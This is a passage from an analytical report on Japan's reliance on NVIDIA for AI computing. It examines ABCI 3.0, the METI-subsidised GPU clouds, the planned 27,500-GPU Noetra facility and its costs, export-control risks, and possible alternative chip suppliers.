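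The promise probably mattered less to ABCI 3.0 than the budget and the tender. It may have shortened the wait for GPUs, but the public record is too thin to estimate by how much. It may also have made METI more confident about funding a large purchase during a shortage, although the ministry had already committed to the expansion by December.

Order and shipping dates could settle whether NVIDIA gave AIST priority. NVIDIA and HPE should know when HPE ordered the H200s for AIST, what delivery date NVIDIA first offered and when the chips shipped. It would be strong evidence of priority if AIST's GPUs shipped before those for similar orders that HPE had placed earlier for customers elsewhere whose sites were ready. Shipping on the original date would be much weaker evidence, because NVIDIA might have offered the same date to any customer.

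Losing bids, if there were any, would also help separate Japan's influence from HPE's. If several server makers offered AIST H200s on the same unusually early date, NVIDIA had probably reserved supply for the Japanese project, whichever bidder won. If only HPE could deliver by the autumn, the advantage was more likely HPE's own.

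## Japan's dependence on NVIDIA, from subsidised clouds to the 2026 national AI facility

NVIDIA supplied ABCI 3.0's GPUs, its network and much of the software that users' programs rely on. If that supply stopped, the machine in Kashiwa would deteriorate slowly, but its successor would face problems immediately.

### What a cut-off would do to ABCI 3.0 and its successor

The installed GPUs would keep working, and NVIDIA said in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches. AIST would lose capacity gradually as parts failed. If, for example, 3 per cent of the 6,128 GPUs broke each year and AIST could not replace them, about 5,260 would be left after five years. Obsolescence would do more harm than breakdowns, because developers abroad would by then be using much faster chips, and AIST could not order any without changing supplier.

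The network uses InfiniBand, which NVIDIA acquired when it bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. AIST would eventually run short of spare switches and cables. For a new machine, though, the network is the easiest layer to replace, since several companies sell high-speed Ethernet equipment that can do the same job.

NVIDIA's software is harder to replace. CUDA, its programming platform, runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free framework that also supports other makers' chips, so much of a typical program contains no CUDA code. But on NVIDIA hardware PyTorch uses CUDA libraries for the heavy calculations, and teams that train large models often add their own CUDA code for speed. The copy of CUDA installed at ABCI would keep running after a cut-off, but without security fixes or support for new tools. If AIST built the next ABCI with another company's chips,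 thousands of users who had no say in the purchase would have to adapt any CUDA code they had written, check that it gave the same results and find out why some of it had become slow. NVIDIA can therefore charge a premium of up to roughly what switching would cost the customer.

A disruption at NVIDIA's suppliers could also stop GPU shipments to Japan. NVIDIA relies on TSMC for the processors and mostly on South Korean companies for the memory. It counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries for Vera Rubin, the generation that followed Blackwell, but they would offer little protection if a blockade of Taiwan cut off the one site that cannot be replaced. Switching to AMD would not help, because TSMC makes AMD's processors too.

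American export controls have so far done little to restrict Japan's purchases of AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule that would have capped sales to most countries, but it exempted Japan and 17 other allies. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule. The remaining controls mainly targeted China, other countries under American arms embargoes, and companies headquartered in any of them, so an ordinary Japanese buyer needed no licence. Japan evidently still had access in July 2026, when NVIDIA announced the sale of 27,500 of its newest GPUs there. But Washington had issued and abandoned the licensing rule within four months, and Japan had no vote on either decision. A future restriction could cover repairs and software updates as well as new chips.

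If NVIDIA raised its prices, ABCI 3.0 would be unaffected but its successor would be smaller. The yen's fall against the dollar has already had this effect. The yen figures and dollar conversions in the 2023 and 2026 announcements imply that a dollar cost about 146 yen in 2023 and a little over 160 in 2026. A Japanese buyer would therefore have paid about 10 per cent more in yen for the same GPU in 2026, even if NVIDIA had not changed its dollar price.

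### Six subsidised clouds with the same supplier

METI intended the Cloud Program to support more than one operator, and in April and May 2024 it divided the subsidies among six companies. Sakura Internet could receive up to 50.1 billion yen and SoftBank up to 42.1 billion. The telecoms group KDDI, GMO Internet and two smaller companies, Highreso and Rutilea, shared about 22 billion. The two largest awards made up four fifths of the total.

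All six companies built their services on NVIDIA hardware. Sakura's expansion, first with Hopper and then with Blackwell GPUs, was the largest relative to company size, while SoftBank had more of its own money to add. In July 2025 SoftBank claimed to be running the world's largest DGX SuperPOD, a standard NVIDIA system design, with Blackwell GPUs (SoftBank, 2025). The claim rests on SoftBank's own research and covers only that design. In December SoftBank announced another platform using the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which NVIDIA supplies the main processors as well as the 72 GPUs. In both announcements SoftBank refers to its statement of 10 May 2024, when it received the METI award, and says it will rent capacity to outside companies and research institutions as well as use it within the group.

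The programme therefore created competition among Japanese operators but not among chip suppliers. A developer unhappy with Sakura's prices can move to SoftBank or apply to ABCI, and the move is easy because all three run CUDA. METI was paying to end a shortage quickly, and having six operators try six kinds of chip would have been a poor way to do that. But if NVIDIA could not deliver, all six operators would be affected at once.

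Japan's top-ranked supercomputers also rely heavily on NVIDIA. In the 2025 editions of TOP500, the country's fastest machine was still Fugaku, which RIKEN runs on Fujitsu processors without GPUs, but the machines directly behind it, including ABCI 3.0 and SoftBank's clusters, used NVIDIA GPUs. Fugaku's lead depends on the ranking's use of 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). In 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), ABCI 3.0 has about three times Fugaku's peak speed, so Japan's best public machine for AI work already used American GPUs. TOP500 probably understates NVIDIA's share, because it includes only systems whose owners submit results, and many cloud companies do not.

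### The 27,500-GPU facility

In 2026 METI moved from subsidising clouds to commissioning a model. The FRONTia Project is meant to produce a Japanese foundation model for "physical AI", AI that controls robots and other machines. The ministry works through NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research. On 30 June METI said it would provide 387.3 billion yen for the project, about eleven times the price of HPE's contract for ABCI 3.0 (Jiji Press, *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, 2026).

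The money goes to a project run by AIST and a new company, Noetra. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda are Noetra's core members, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it. AIST leads the more exploratory research, while Noetra develops the model and will set up the data centre. According to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), construction will start in April 2027 and service in June 2028. Until then, Noetra will train on machines belonging to Japan-based providers. SoftBank has promised to supply AI infrastructure, so it is both an owner of Noetra and one of its suppliers, and METI had already subsidised some of the equipment involved. Noetra plans to release a first model by March 2027, more than a year before its own GPUs are due to be running.

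Compared with ABCI 3.0, the design hands NVIDIA more of the machine.

| | ABCI 3.0 | Noetra facility |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 6,128 NVIDIA H200 | 27,500 NVIDIA Rubin |
| Main processors | Intel | 13,750 NVIDIA Vera |
| Network between nodes | NVIDIA InfiniBand | NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet |
| System design | HPE, for AIST | NVIDIA's DSX reference design |
| Full service | January 2025 | June 2028 (planned) |

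Ethernet is an open standard, so Noetra could in principle replace the Ethernet equipment with another company's. The GPUs and main processors come as a single rack, so it is much harder to change one without the other.

The consultancy IDC expects the facility to have at least 30 times the theoretical speed of ABCI 3.0 in FP8. It will have about 4.5 times as many GPUs, so each Rubin would be nearly seven times as fast as an H200 on this measure. The two machines will open less than four years apart, which suggests how far Japan would fall behind if it missed a generation of GPUs.

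### What it costs and what is still open

No price has been published, so outsiders can only estimate the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* estimates that the GPUs would fill 382 racks at $5 million to $7 million each, or $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion in all. At the exchange rate of July 2026, that is roughly 310 billion to 430 billion yen, so the racks alone could use up all of the first year's money. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a broader estimate from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, which would come to $6.6 billion for Noetra's 140 megawatts. That is slightly more than the one trillion yen METI has said it may spend over five years. Costs do not rise exactly in proportion to power, and private investors may pay for part of the site, but METI's money also has to cover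 engineers, data and the use of other companies' machines before 2028.

The trillion yen is also a maximum. NEDO's call for proposals, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), limits the first contract to the end of March 2028 and provides for yearly reviews by outside experts, who may recommend changes or a halt. These reviews give the government a lot of power over Noetra but almost none over NVIDIA. The contract ends about three months before the data centre is supposed to open. By then Noetra will presumably have ordered and paid for most of the GPUs, so cancelling would save little on hardware.

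NEDO planned to sign that contract in late August 2026. None of its seven groups of selection criteria covers where the chips come from or whether a second supplier could replace them. However, applicants had to identify their main risks, including risks to computing resources, and explain how they would deal with them. NEDO keeps the selection process confidential, so outsiders cannot see what Noetra answered.

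Delivery looks less risky than the price. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin racks are already running at Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies. Noetra's building will not be ready for them until 2028, so the priority in the queue that Huang offered Japan in 2023 should be worth much less to Noetra. But Rubin will be about two years old when Noetra starts using it, whereas AIST had H200s in service a year after NVIDIA announced them. Noetra's order is also small compared with those of NVIDIA's largest customers. According to *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026), Microsoft eventually plans data centres with hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin systems.

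The government is paying for the first stage with bonds meant for decarbonisation, The Next Web reports, although a data centre drawing 140 megawatts all year would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity. In its basic plan, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, NEDO answers this concern by arguing that domestic models will help make industry more efficient, and that if Japan depended on foreign models, their developers would decide how much power Japan's AI uses. The second argument applies at least as well to chips, but the plan applies it only to models.

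### Alternatives to NVIDIA

Preferred Networks has the most direct Japanese alternative. The company designs the MN-Core accelerators and has used them in its own clusters for years. METI announced funding for its next accelerator on the day Nishimura met Huang in late 2023. In November 2024 Preferred Networks presented the MN-Core L1000, which it aimed to release in 2026. The chip stacks memory directly on the processor to shorten the wait for data that limits GPUs when they produce text. That makes it a candidate for running finished models, which could become the larger part of Japan's demand, but not for the training that ABCI 3.0 and Noetra do. Preferred Networks has meanwhile invested in Noetra, and its engineers will work on a model trained on NVIDIA's GPUs (Preferred Networks, 2026), so the company evidently does not think its own chips can do this training yet.

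Rapidus works on a different layer, manufacturing. In July 2025 it announced that its plant had produced its first working 2-nanometre transistors, with mass production planned for 2027. If it succeeds, Preferred Networks could have advanced chips made in Japan, and the two companies agreed in January 2025 to explore this with Sakura Internet. Rapidus alone could not make Japan independent of NVIDIA, because someone would still have to design a competitive chip and its software. Rapidus also relies on process technology from IBM and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

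AMD's chips are the easiest alternative to buy. NEC used AMD's MI300A in a supercomputer for Japanese fusion researchers that began operating in 2025, so a Japanese public institute can get a working system with AMD chips. The main obstacle for AI developers is moving their software to AMD's chips. A second American supplier would protect Japan against high prices or a long queue at NVIDIA, but not against a change in American law.

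RIKEN's choice of NVIDIA GPUs for FugakuNEXT, the successor to Fugaku, is the clearest sign of where Japanese engineers think the performance is. The new machine, which Tom's Hardware describes as a $740 million system due around 2030, will combine the GPUs with Fujitsu's processors. This lets RIKEN keep Fujitsu's design team in business, which would be hard to rebuild once lost. But NVIDIA will supply the part of the machine that does most of the AI calculation, and Japan will lose its main public example of a supercomputer that, like Fugaku, needs no foreign processors.

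### Sovereignty in name only?

The Next Web wrote that Japan had "handed the entire stack to a single American vendor", which is close to true for hardware. Noetra plans to buy its GPUs, and a supplier cannot end that arrangement as easily as a cloud contract, so the outlet's description of Japan as owning the models while renting the chips is too harsh.

Japanese officials and executives defend the project mainly by talking about data and models. Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, called a strong AI ecosystem a lifeline for a country poor in resources and prone to disasters. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, said Japan might be able to build an alternative to American and Chinese AI systems. NEC's chief executive, Takayuki Morita, said that developing Japanese models and widening the country's options was critical for economic security. None of them said in these remarks what would happen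 if the supply of NVIDIA chips stopped.

NEDO's terms partly support their argument. The agency intends to hold the intellectual property in the main model, instead of leaving it with the contractor as Japanese research programmes usually do, so that SoftBank or Sony cannot keep the model for their own business. In its project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, NEDO promises to release the trained weights within Japan during the project. Those weights could run on another maker's chips after some conversion. Engineers who have trained a large model from scratch would also keep most of what they learned if they had to change hardware. After a cut-off in 2029, Japan would therefore still have a model, the people who built it and a working machine.

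IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), by its analyst Shinya Kato, places Japan between independence and subordination because it has handed control over computing to NVIDIA while trying to keep its data and models. Kato rejects both the praise for an all-Japanese achievement and the dismissal of it as dependence on one vendor, though he says that using NVIDIA's technology could deepen the dependence. He thinks execution matters more. The 44 investors include direct competitors, and the project needs them to pool factory data that each regards as secret. If they hold back their best data, or each demands a model suited to its own products, Noetra could end up with something that nobody wants to use. That risk is real and would exist whoever supplied the chips, though this is one analyst's judgement, from a firm that sells advice to the industry, and he offers no inside information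 about the contract.

It does bear on sovereignty, though, because NVIDIA gives away models too. According to IDC, in the week of the Noetra announcement, Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and other companies committed to building on NVIDIA's open models for robots, Cosmos and Isaac GR00T. Those three robot makers are also on Noetra's list of participating companies. They can reasonably use both, and a company that has downloaded an open model can keep it. But NVIDIA's models are available now, while Noetra does not expect its model for the physical world until fiscal 2030. If Japanese robot makers have built their products around Cosmos by then, Japan will depend on NVIDIA for models as well as chips, and Noetra's model will have to be clearly better to persuade them to switch.

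If Noetra buys new GPUs about every three years, as AIST has for ABCI, it will have to choose replacements in 2031, when METI's five-year plan ends. Preferred Networks, AMD or any other supplier that wants the order has until then to show that a large model can be trained on its chips. METI could help by paying Noetra to test part of its work on those chips before 2031, which would cost little compared with 387.3 billion yen and would give Japan bargaining power.
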